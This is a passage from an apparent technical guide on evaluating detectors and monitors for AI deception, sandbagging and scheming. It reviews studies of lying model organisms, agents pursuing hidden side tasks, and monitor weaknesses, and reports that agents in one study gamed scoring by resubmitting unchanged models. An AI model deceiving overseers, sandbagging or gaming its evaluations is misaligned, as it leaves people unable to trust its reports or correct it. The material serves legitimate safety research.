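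Damage doesn't always make a fault easier to find. Among 19 of the *Lottery* models, the logit lens found more signs of the habit in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Among the medical models, signs of gender bias were more common where chat quality had fallen, while signs of racial bias were more common in models that had kept their medical accuracy. A builder therefore can't correct a score for damage by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. These findings are only correlations. Wang and colleagues also warn that developers could train test models to do well on the five measures without making them more realistic.

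### Detectors that recognize the model

A detector can get a high score on correctly labeled transcripts without detecting the fault. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez et al.) tested sandbagging detectors that convert a text into numbers and classify it as honest or deceptive. Recall was 89% (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. The detectors had learned to recognize which model wrote a text, and could even separate two sets of honest texts if different models had written them.

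The same study also found that monitors that read transcripts for suspicious behavior tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. Since sandbagging produces wrong answers, such a monitor appears to detect it well unless the test also includes honest mistakes.

Sandbagging can still be detected despite the collapse to 2%. *Same Question, Different Lies* describes a method called cross-context consistency, which asks the same question in several ways and reached 67% recall at a 5% false positive rate. A model that can't do a task tends to fail in the same places each time, while one that is pretending has to choose again where to fail, and its choices are inconsistent.

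### Six checks, in order

The first two checks need only more transcripts, so a builder can run them before training any new models.

1. Take the good and bad transcripts from the same model, and include honest mistakes among the good ones. A detector fails if its recall collapses while its false positive rate stays the same. The good transcripts must really be good. As *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns, if a model is also sandbagging on the tasks that serve as the honest comparison, its scores on the real test will look low next to them.

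2. Compare honest transcripts from one model with honest transcripts from another. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. A value of 0.9 means that the detector is recognizing the model, its style or its training. For a fault that researchers trained in, the best comparison is a twin that had the same training without the fault. In an experiment described in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, training a model on false labels changed its behavior on unrelated tests, but training on true labels changed it in the same way. Without the second model, the change would have looked like learned dishonesty.

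3. Test each organism on unrelated tasks, using the five measures above, and run the detector on its answers. Garbled reasoning or unprompted talk about the fault means that the organism needs repair. If the detector flags recipes and travel advice as often as it flags lies, it is probably responding to the damage.

4. Build each fault with several recipes and match how often it appears. Three would be a reasonable minimum, one of them mixed into post-training or distilled. Suppose a detector's AUROC is 0.92, 0.88 and 0.61 on the three versions. The average of 0.80 would hide a failure, and a difference of 0.05 between this detector and another could easily depend on which recipes the builder happened to choose.

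5. Have people review a random sample of labels of both kinds. They should see how the model behaved when the situation changed, as well as the transcript, but not the detector's scores. If 10 of 100 reviewed lies turn out to be something else, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. At 10%, even a perfect detector would have a recall of only 90%. Disagreement between reviewers is also a warning, because some faults have no sharp boundary. In Szablewski and colleagues' study, an automated judge matched the known labels 99.2% of the time for false cake facts but only 88.6% of the time for a preference for Italian food.

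6. Search for leaked cues. Train a simple classifier on nothing but length, then on formatting, then on the topic or the source of the transcript. If length alone gives an AUROC of 0.80, a detector that scores 0.85 has shown very little, and the builder should pair each bad transcript with a good one of similar length. Weak cues can matter too. In the medical models, flagging every bullet list would give an AUROC of only about 0.55, but it would catch 11% of the organism's transcripts at a 1.5% false positive rate.

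If a cue always coincides with the label, more data of the same kind won't separate the two. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained only on cases where the true answer was also the answer the model was supposed to give, so there was no way to tell from the data which of the two a probe had learned. Adding labeled cases where the two answers differed, along with more training data, brought the AUROC to 1.000 in the main experiment.

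### Can an unnatural model still rank methods?

A benchmark's builder could argue that absolute scores don't matter much as long as the benchmark ranks the methods correctly. Cooney and colleagues defend their test of prompted lies partly on these grounds, accepting that some prompts may change what the model believes but considering the test useful for comparing detectors. The argument holds if a flaw raises or lowers every method's score by about the same amount.

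A flaw in a test model makes a comparison of methods wrong if one method benefits from the flaw more than the others. In the comments on *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a team describes a tool that looks for text to which a test model assigns a much higher probability than a clean reference model does. The team reports that the tool identifies AuditBench's faults 73% of the time on average, better than every other tool evaluated so far. But the tool works by finding training data that the model leaks, and the team points out that future deceptive models would not leak it. On a model without such leaks, another tool might well be better.

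The ranking of methods can also change between kinds of model organism. On prompted lies, two older detectors in Cooney and colleagues' study had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85, and their new probe had 0.81. On models trained to lie, the new probe had 0.65, and the older detectors had 0.52 and 0.50. Badly placed thresholds explain some of this change, since the new probe and one of the older detectors had the same AUROC on the trained models (0.75). Thresholds can't explain why the other older detector had the highest AUROC on prompted lies and the lowest on the trained models. Wang and colleagues found that results also depend on the fault. All three of their interpretability tools helped an auditor find a racial bias, but one made the auditor worse at finding an age bias.

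The best evidence for the reply would be that methods rank similarly on planted and natural faults, but showing this takes more methods than most studies include. With three methods, two unrelated rankings agree completely one time in six. With six methods, unrelated rankings agree on at least 12 of the 15 pairs about 7% of the time, and on at least 13 about 3% of the time. The set should include methods that could exploit a suspected flaw, such as leaked text, because their ranks are the most likely to change. Where there are too few natural cases, a builder can at least compare rankings across recipes for planting the fault. If the ranking changes from one recipe to the next, there is little reason to expect it to hold for natural faults.

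## Splitting the data and choosing between methods

If the ranking of detectors can change between kinds of test model, a developer who compares detectors only on data like the training set will tend to pick one that works only on such data. To avoid this, the builder should divide the benchmark before anyone trains anything, and write down what each part is for.

### Dividing the ladder

In the five-step ladder for coding agents, steps 1 to 3 suit training and tuning because builders can make as many transcripts as they can pay for. Steps 4 and 5 are small, expensive and closest to the target, so both should be held out. Developers can later use step 4 to choose between a few finalists, but then only step 5 remains held out.

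Developers also need some transcripts from steps 1 to 3 for validation. If the builder draws these at random, transcripts from the same model organism or the same coding task will end up in both the training and the validation data. It is safer to keep all transcripts from one source in the same set. The same precaution applies to related material in different steps. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests probes for detecting calls in which an AI agent leaks information. It trains the probes on five scenarios and tests them on a sixth, holding out each scenario in turn. It also drops from training any family of cases that appears in the held-out scenario.

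Feng and colleagues' results show how much such overlap can matter. Two of their test sets contain assistants that deceive users about function calls. In one, the assistant pretends that a failed or nonexistent function worked, and in the other it hides calls from the user. Adding the hidden calls to a classifier's training data raised the share of false success reports it caught from 0.6% to 28.4%. Benchmark designers who treated the two sets as unrelated would report this gain as generalization to a new kind of failure.

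Each developer should then write down a selection rule, including how many combinations of settings to try and which measure decides. For an activation probe on the coding ladder, the rule might read as follows:

> Try 20 random combinations of layer, training length and regularization. For each combination, train three probes, leaving out step 1, 2 or 3 in turn, and compute each probe's AUROC on the step it wasn't trained on. Choose the combination with the highest average AUROC. If the top two are within 0.01, choose the one with the shorter training. Train a new probe with those settings on all three steps, and set its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless validation transcripts. Run this probe once on steps 4 and 5.

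### Two settings under three rules

Suppose a team has narrowed the 20 combinations down to two. All the scores below are invented.

| | Pooled validation | Step 1 left out | Step 2 left out | Step 3 left out | Average of the left-out steps | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Setting 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

With pooled validation, the team would choose setting 1, which has an AUROC of 0.57 on the final step, little better than guessing. The validation transcripts come from the same three steps as the training data, so a probe can do well by learning cues peculiar to each step, such as the wording of the prompts on step 1. If the team instead validates on a step left out of training, that step's cues are missing from the training data, and the team would choose setting 2, which scores 0.73 on the final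 step.

Oracle selection would also lead to setting 2. The team could therefore report that its leave-one-step-out rule lost nothing compared with oracle selection, while pooled validation would have lost 0.16.

Chance alone would also be unlikely to produce a difference this large between the two averages. With 50 bad and 50 good transcripts per step, the standard error of one AUROC in this range is about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two averages of three AUROCs each is about 0.04. The observed difference of 0.13 is about three times that, while a difference of 0.03 would not have justified preferring either setting.

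The average of 0.78 is still not a good forecast for the final step. When step 1 is left out, the probe trains on more realistic transcripts than it is tested on, which is the reverse of what it will face later. Only leaving out step 3 tests the probe on a step above all those in its training data. In the example, the scores from that test (0.59 and 0.75) are also the closest to the final ones. A builder with enough transcripts on step 3 could reasonably choose between methods by that score and use the other two as a check.

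Leaving steps out can also lead to the wrong choice. Each trial probe trains on two steps instead of three, so the rule may favor settings that suit small data sets. This effect can be severe when there are very few steps, as DomainBed's results on Colored MNIST showed. Mislabeled transcripts on one step can also largely determine the average.

A more serious problem arises when the lower steps share something that the final step lacks. Steps 1 to 3 use the same two small models, and researchers induced every fault in them. A third setting might have a probe that responds to how those two models phrase a denial. It could score 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84 on the left-out steps but 0.55 on the final one, and the rule would select it. To catch this, the team could leave out a subject model or a training recipe instead of a step. The choice should depend on what will change at the final step. If that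 step uses a new subject model, validation should also test on a model that was left out.

### Limiting looks at the final step

A held-out step becomes less informative each time someone uses it to choose between methods. Suppose 20 detectors all have a true AUROC of 0.75 on a final step with 50 bad and 50 good transcripts. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 0.84 on average, with the extra 0.09 due to luck. Detectors tested on the same transcripts tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but nobody can tell by how much from the winning score alone.

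*Grounding Probes* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinated answers, is unusually open about having used its evaluation data to choose the weight for mixing two scores. It also reports that its main result is the best of eight pairings, on data already used to score about 944 configurations. To estimate how much this inflated the score, the researchers repeatedly chose the best of 84 combinations on a random half of the data and scored it on the other half. Over 400 repetitions, the score on the first half was too high by only 0.002 AUROC.

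That figure is reassuring for a test set like theirs, with 2,700 responses, but it doesn't justify the same freedom on a top step with little data. Both halves also came from the same source, so the check measured only sampling luck. It missed how much the researchers gained from knowing what suits that source, which is the main advantage of oracle selection.

A builder can limit how many times each method is run on the final transcripts by keeping them private, running submitted detectors on them, and recording every run. The simplest rule is one run per method. The builder should produce oracle results, which use settings chosen on the final step itself, only after that run and report them separately. The builder can remove the luck involved in picking the best-scoring settings by choosing them on half of the final step and scoring them on the other half.

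### MOOD

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark around data missing from a monitor's training set. They studied guard models, which are classifiers that label a conversation safe or unsafe. Commercial and open guard models have already trained on so much safety data that very few known failures are new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models, starting from general pretrained models. The training set deliberately leaves out several failures that researchers have known about for years, so that these are new to the guard models.

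The benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests a way of building monitors, and can't fairly score a finished product whose training data are secret. The failures are new to the guard model's safety training but may have appeared in its pretraining.

The guard models were trained on 85,164 labeled conversations. The user messages came from a public collection, one language model wrote replies with a set degree of harmful intent, and another graded the harm. To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues had a judge model search samples of the training data for each of the seven failures. It found matches in at most 4% of the samples for six of the failures and in up to 7.8% for the seventh, in which the assistant tries to control the user. They attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the judge. They also found that the training and test conversations overlapped considerably in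 length and reading difficulty.

They then added two anomaly detectors, which estimate how unusual a conversation is rather than how harmful. One measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts the text. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's internal state h in the guard model and the states of safe training conversations:

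distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the average of the safe states and Σ their covariance, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where safe conversations vary little. The combined score is

guard score + λ × anomaly score.

Feng and colleagues chose the largest mixing weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and used no out-of-distribution data to choose it. For every method, they set the alarm threshold to flag 1% (about 22) of 2,160 familiar safe conversations. The results below are for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B.

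| Test set | Conversations | Recall, guard model | Recall with both anomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 784 | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| False reports about functions | 1,458 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden function calls | 1,488 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9% | 59.9% |
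| Controlling the user | 1,499 | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight sets | | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The paper's averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, include the familiar conversations as one of the eight sets. The guard model's recall is 90.8% on that set but averages 31.3% on the seven unfamiliar sets, where the anomaly detectors add about 8 points.

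Neither average describes any single set well. The combination helps a lot with jailbreaks and scheming but catches almost nothing in three of the sets. Perplexity works on flattery because many of the words are unusual. But a lie about one function call changes only a few words in a long conversation, so averaging over the whole text hides the change.

The rule for λ strictly limits which data can be used, but it can also be too cautious. With Gemma 2 27B, adding both detectors raised the average over the unfamiliar sets by only 0.4 points (from 32.9% to 33.3%), while adding the distance detector alone raised it by 3.0 points. The rule probably gave the combined detectors very little weight. A developer could have picked a better λ by looking at the unfamiliar sets, but those sets would then no longer have provided a fair test.

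Feng and colleagues' choice of distance detector was less clean. The detector can use states from the original language model or from the guard model, and can combine a conversation's states in three ways, which gives six variants. They report that one variant worked best, based on recall on the test sets themselves, and they used it for their main results. It raised the average over the unfamiliar sets by 6.8 points, compared with 0.6 to 2.1 for the other five. It was also the best on familiar conversations, so an in-distribution rule would have selected it too, but only by a margin of about two conversations in 784. There was also a good reason to choose it before testing, because it uses the state from which the guard model makes its own decision. If they had recorded that choice in advance, the selection would not cast doubt on the result.

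More varied training data helped with some failures. When the guard model trained on six of the unfamiliar sets, its recall on the seventh rose to 81.6% for scheming and 40.7% for hidden function calls. To see how much of this came from similarity between sets, Feng and colleagues also trained separate guard models, each with one extra set, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models not trained on the tested set flagged it. Together, the six models caught 58.4% of scheming and 23.5% of hidden function calls. For the other five failures, the single model did about as well as the six separate models or somewhat worse.

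### Harmless controls on every step

The anomaly detectors raised many false alarms. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the training set. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With both anomaly detectors added, it flagged 97.8%, at the same threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The distance detector caused most of these false alarms. Combined with the guard model, it flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, compared with 10.9% for the perplexity detector.

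The researchers fixed much of the problem by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance detector's training data. The detector then flagged 7.6% of harmless Swahili conversations, and its average recall on misaligned conversations did not fall. Developers can do the same for any new kind of harmless conversation they have noticed. But 7.6% is still far above the intended 1%, and MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether the retrained detector misses those.

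If MOOD had contained only unfamiliar failures, a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have scored very well. Every realism step therefore needs harmless controls that include whatever is new at that step. On step 3 of the coding ladder, these could be sessions in which a simulated tool fails and the agent honestly reports it. On step 4, they could be sessions in which the agent finds a colleague's password and leaves it alone. A few dozen controls are enough to reveal a disastrous false positive rate like the one in Swahili, but showing that the rate is probably below 1% takes about 300 controls with no false alarms.

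The builder should keep the threshold from the lower steps when running these controls. Resetting it on each new step would hide the false alarms users would see in deployment.

### Held-out tests for alignment training

Alignment training needs the same separation between tuning and testing, especially when automated systems can try hundreds of methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks whose test examples they could not see. They received no scores from a further, held-out benchmark.

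This benchmark had to meet two criteria. It had to test the same mechanism as the others, and it had to come from a different distribution. For example, a model that lies under pressure and a model that lies because it was told to are both deceptive, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Since the agents had worked on lying under pressure, the held-out benchmark also tested that, with new incentives to deceive. The change of distribution took one of three forms:

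| What changes | Failure | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Power seeking | Unseen text-adventure games from the same collection |
| Domain | Hallucination | A different data set, on the accuracy of summaries |
| Format | Prompt injection | Agent tasks with tools |

For all ten failures, the method with the best score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. Chen and colleagues then picked one method per failure for wider testing, choosing the leading method with the highest held-out score. This turned the held-out benchmark into a validation set, as they point out, so they used audits with Petri as the final test. The chosen methods reduced bad behavior in the audits for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one benchmark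 to improve, the results did not generalize.

The same tool can be a final test in one experiment and a training target in the next. In a later part of the study, an agent tried to directly improve the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but it is a validation score because the agent had tested more than 50 solutions against the same kind of audit.

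Builders of a realism ladder often break the same-mechanism rule on purpose, for example by going from prompted lies to trained ones. If a defense fails on the higher step, they can't tell whether it depended on details of its training data or failed because the mechanism changed. A second set of prompted lies from a different source helps separate these explanations. A lie detector that fails on the second set has probably overfitted, while one that passes there but fails on trained lies has a problem with the new mechanism.

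In alignment training, a check that the model can still do its work plays the role of a harmless control. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of three ability tests lay entirely below the original model's. This check was weak because, with 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Every method passed, even though instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A builder who cares about a loss of 5 points needs a larger test and a rule that states the largest acceptable loss.

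The agents also tried to exploit the scoring. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score, and one of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard. A benchmark can remove this incentive by averaging the scores of repeated submissions instead of keeping the best one.

### Aletheia's Quest

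A lie-detection contest in July 2026 kept validation and final testing apart on a larger scale. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) reports that nine independent teams produced the data and that the final ranking depended on average AUROC across held-out test sets. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), an earlier call for data set builders, offered each team up to $25,000 plus $2,000 in computing. It asked for lies that went beyond an existing public benchmark and required teams to keep their data private until after the contest. Competitors had to build general detectors rather than one for each data set.

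During the contest, teams followed their progress on a validation leaderboard. EleutherAI (2026), a research group that led the leaderboard for most of the month, describes several problems with it. Teams could submit a detector every 30 minutes, and the leaderboard used only two validation sets, each with transcripts from three families of models. A baseline that asked a language model to judge the transcript already had an average AUROC of 0.96 on one set, but only 0.56 on the other. EleutherAI's best detector without access to model internals improved on this baseline by 0.005 on the easy set and 0.33 on the hard one, so the leaderboard in effect ranked teams by the hard set.

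The organizers also changed the measure from balanced accuracy to AUROC after the third week. The baseline had scored only 0.82 in balanced accuracy on the easy set, so developers could improve on it by placing the threshold better. After the change, threshold placement no longer affected the score. A selection rule should fix the measure from the start, because developers will tune to whichever measure is in use.

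EleutherAI concluded that the leaderboard no longer distinguished well between the top detectors, since two could score within a few thousandths of each other and still behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of lie. Its researchers therefore assembled 28 data sets of their own, with 6,168 transcripts. When they later ran five activation probes on a wide range of such data, each probe did well on at least one data set and significantly worse than guessing on at least one other. On the last day, another team took the lead among detectors with access to model internals, with a validation AUROC of about 0.97.

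The top scores were lower on the hidden tests. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight of the ten test sets, on which the best entry with access to internals averaged 0.868. That entry may not have come from the validation leader, but none of the 30 published entries averaged more, so a validation score of 0.97 would overstate how well any of them did on these sets. This doesn't prove that teams had overfitted to the leaderboard, because the new lies may have been harder to detect. The best score on a single test set ranged from 0.61, for transcripts of the bluffing game Blood on the Clocktower, to 0.99.

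Al Zami and colleagues also tested their own detector, which adds up two signals from a model's internal states. One signal comes from comparing deceptive with honest role-play, and the other from comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can. On the public benchmark Liars' Bench, this detector had beaten a simple trained probe for all four subject models, for example by 0.906 to 0.778 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the probe did better on the contest's test sets, so choosing between the two by their Liars' Bench scores would have meant picking the weaker one for the contest. The probe averaged 0.784 on those test sets, which would have placed it 5th of 30, and their detector averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th.

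The result is credible because they fixed their protocol before reading any test transcripts and recorded a hash of it, a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. They also disclosed two departures from the protocol. It named one main condition, in which the detector ignored the subject model's written reasoning, and several secondary ones. When the detector included the reasoning, its average rose to 0.758, and the role-play signal alone reached 0.799, enough for third place. Without the fixed protocol, they could easily have reported third place and left out the 16th-place result.

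## Choosing baselines and matching conditions

Al Zami and colleagues ran a simple probe on the same test sets as their lie detector, and the probe scored higher. Without that comparison, they would not have known that a simpler method did better. Any detector's score on a held-out step is hard to interpret without other methods' scores on the same transcripts. The comparison must also be fair. In DomainBed, ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) performed about as well as specialized methods once it received the same tuning. A builder therefore needs to choose which baselines to run and which conditions they should share with the new defense.

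### Five baselines

The first baseline is a classifier that uses only surface features such as length or word counts, the same kind used to find leaked cues. These features can be surprisingly informative. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to detect lies that four open models had been prompted to tell. Using only compressed word counts for the question and the reply, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.78 on Mistral's transcripts and 0.91 on Gemma's.

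Test cases with misleading wording can show whether a detector relies on more than the wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such cases in a different task, predicting which capabilities a request calls for. Probes on a model's internal states were right about 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text classifiers.

For methods that read activations, the second baseline is a simple probe. One of the simplest averages the internal states h over deceptive examples and over honest ones, then scores a new transcript by

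score = (μ_deceptive − μ_honest) · h.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes this probe and ordinary logistic regression among its baselines. It also fits a separate probe to each data set to estimate the best score a probe could reach on it.

A simple probe with default settings is often too easy to beat. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on pairs of prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception. With the usual pair, the average AUROC over ten data sets was 0.689, and on one set it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Of the dozens of other pairs they tried, the one that did best on validation data averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each data set in hindsight (oracle selection) gave 0.797. A new kind of probe that averaged 0.72 would therefore improve on the default no more than changing the prompts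 does.

The third baseline is a prompted model, ideally the same model that the new method builds on. Both then have the same general abilities, so a difference in their results is easier to attribute to the method. The fourth is a stronger prompted model, which shows how much of the fault a good reader can find in the transcript. If it fails too, the labels may be wrong, or the transcript may not contain the evidence.

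The last baseline uses the same data and compute as the new method, but in the simplest possible way. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* compared combinations of three different monitors with three copies of one monitor, and the best combination improved detection 2.4 times as much as the copies did. Without that baseline, readers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from running a monitor three times. Extra compute doesn't always help much. MOOD's larger guard model caught only 1.6 percentage points more of the unfamiliar failures than one a third of its size.

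New alignment training methods need similar comparisons. The prompted baseline is the original model with a system prompt asking for the desired behavior, and the matched baseline is the original model after the same amount of training on ordinary good answers. If either baseline reduces misbehavior as much as the new method does, whatever distinguishes the method from ordinary training is probably unnecessary.

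### A trained lie detector against a plain question

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) compare a specialized lie detector with a prompted one. They suspected that earlier detectors had failed because those detectors had learned from text that the subject model hadn't written, so they got open models to lie in their own words in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families. In one setting, a chess model was told that playing too well would lead to its shutdown. In another, the model learned from examples that a star marked the correct answer, chose a wrong answer because it had a star, and then justified the choice without mentioning the star.

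An answer counted as an apparent lie if it contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally. GPT-5 then reviewed the apparent lies with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the category, but the annotator checked only about ten cases per category.

The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer with a single letter whether it contained a lie. Each training run used about 5,000 examples, half of them lies, from half of the lie types. On those types, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a more varied mixture of lies closed the gap between the two groups.

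Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning. This figure appears to be for Qwen's own lies, while the fine-tuned detectors judged Gemma's, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the benefit of size alone. But Hopkins and colleagues also report that larger prompted models often beat the fine-tuned detectors. Comparing the detectors only with the original Gemma models on familiar lies would have shown a gain of 0.35, but not that larger prompted models often do better.

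The detectors carried over best between lies that looked alike. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

1. The model may be unable to inspect its own decisions. Whatever made it follow the star may not be available when it explains its answer, so it makes up a plausible reason. Training it to confess can't supply the missing information. This would fit the finding that models did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked about themselves.
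2. Some of the labeled lies may be reflexes of the kind that Smith and colleagues describe, and a detector trained on them may learn to recognize agreement.
3. The pressure may change what the model believes, so that the detector learns to recognize a change of context.

The first explanation would be a reason to prefer detectors that read the transcript as an outsider. Under either of the other two, part of the poor transfer would come from the labels, so a better detector might not score higher.

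The result also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Hopkins and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and let the detector answer without reasoning first. *Training deliberative monitors for black box scheming* reports more success with a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B. On six out-of-distribution data sets, the model detected scheming better than several small prompted models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was cheaper to run. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with only a prompt, but they cost more.

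### Tuning the prompt

A prompted baseline can perform poorly just because its prompt is weak. In Hopkins and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.80 before fine-tuning, depending on the type of lie and the prompt format.

No single prompt suits every monitor either. *No One Monitor Fits All* tested five monitoring strategies with five models on two types of task. A direct question was enough for GPT-5, but GPT-4o's AUROC rose by 0.31 with blind debate, in which the judge reads the arguments of two debaters but not the transcript. A developer who compared a new detector only with GPT-4o using the direct question could easily have credited the detector with an advantage that a better prompting strategy would have erased.

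Giving a prompted baseline an equal number of tries therefore means searching for prompts separately for each monitor model. Sometimes the search finds no better prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried eight other prompts for their Gemini classifiers and saw no significant improvement, which makes their baseline more convincing.

Prompts also change how readily a monitor raises an alarm. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), asking monitors to provide evidence made them miss fewer safety and permission violations, but false alarms rose sharply. A comparison of prompts therefore also needs matched false positive rates.

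### Matching thresholds

A published false positive rate can be wrong. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported that their activation probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce this result only by following the released code where it differed from the published method.

The probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages these scores over the response. The code pooled the tokens from all harmless responses and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceed, but it should have used the average score that 1% of harmless responses exceed. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

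An invented example shows how pooling can set the threshold too low. Of 1,000 harmless responses, 970 have 200 tokens each and low scores, while 30 have five tokens each and high scores. The short responses contribute only 150 of the 194,150 tokens, so they hardly affect the pooled threshold. But all 30 set off the alarm, so the false positive rate is at least 3%. AUROC can't reveal this mistake, and in a comparison at a nominal 1% false positive rate, a rival detector with a correct threshold would look worse than it is.

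Refusals can also make thresholds hard to match. *Telling FIBS* compared probes with prompted monitors on agents working in simulated environments. In half of the sessions in one environment, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task, such as a bank transfer that the user never requested. The detectors scored every step. Some commercial monitors refused to judge certain steps, and the study counted each refusal as an alarm. For sessions run by the open model Nemotron-3 Ultra, the detectors caught the following shares of the steps taken after the side task began:

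| Detector | Recall at up to 1% false positives | At up to 2% | At up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, averaged over layers | 45.6% | 63.7% | 78.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra, monitoring itself | 22.4% | 39.2% | 65.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 17.3% | 88.9% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 refused nearly 2% of the harmless steps, so no threshold could bring its false positive rate down to 1%. The probes easily beat Haiku at a 1% false positive rate, but Haiku beats them by 10 points at 5%.

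Every way of counting a monitor's refusals biases its results. On another agent's sessions, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of the bad steps and 5% of the good ones. Counting refusals as "no alarm" would make its AUROC no better than guessing, and leaving them out would discard about half of the bad steps. Builders should report refusals separately and include at least one monitor that they can run themselves. In this study, the open model Kimi K3 refused none of the steps it was asked to score in the same environment.

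These thresholds all came from the test steps. That treats the detectors equally, but it doesn't show how well a threshold chosen in advance would perform. Kramár and colleagues instead set their probes' thresholds on validation data from a different distribution. Their prompted classifiers answer only yes or no, so they have no threshold to adjust. For comparisons like this, a builder can also set the probe's threshold to match the prompted model's false positive rate and compare recall at that rate.

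### What activations add

A probe with a lower score than a text monitor may still be useful if it catches cases that the monitor misses. Natarajan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, that tested for this by comparing a text monitor alone with the same monitor combined with a probe. The value of internal access is then

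gain = performance of monitor and probe together − performance of monitor alone.

The combination needs its own threshold, because two detectors that each flag 1% of good transcripts can flag up to 2% together. A looser threshold on the monitor alone might have caught just as many extra cases. Another useful control is to combine the monitor with a second text monitor instead of the probe.

*Telling FIBS* includes a test in which two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal but only one is lying, so the text alone can't show which. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Part of that separation could come from some other difference between the two models, so a comparison within each model is more convincing. When the researchers asked each of eight organisms about goals it had and goals it didn't have, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of them.

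But the organisms' own answers contained much the same information. The researchers asked each one whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. This requires access to the model's output probabilities but no training. The median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, so the probe's deeper access did not improve the typical result.

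Probes had a much larger advantage on the agent sessions. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe caught 73.0% of the side-task steps at a 1% false positive rate, while the same model, used as a monitor reading the transcript, caught 30.2%. Internal access is only one possible reason for the gap, because the probe was trained on 152,980 labeled examples and the monitor had only a prompt. A text classifier trained on the same examples would help separate the effect of access from the effect of training.

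The detectors also had different information. The monitors could not see the system prompt that assigned the side task, or the agent's reasoning. The probes read activations, which can reflect anything in the agent's context, including Kimi K3's earlier reasoning. A fairer comparison would also include a monitor that reads the agent's full context. Even without the full context, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of Kimi K3's side-task steps, slightly more than the best probe (64.5%).

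### Trading access for data and compute

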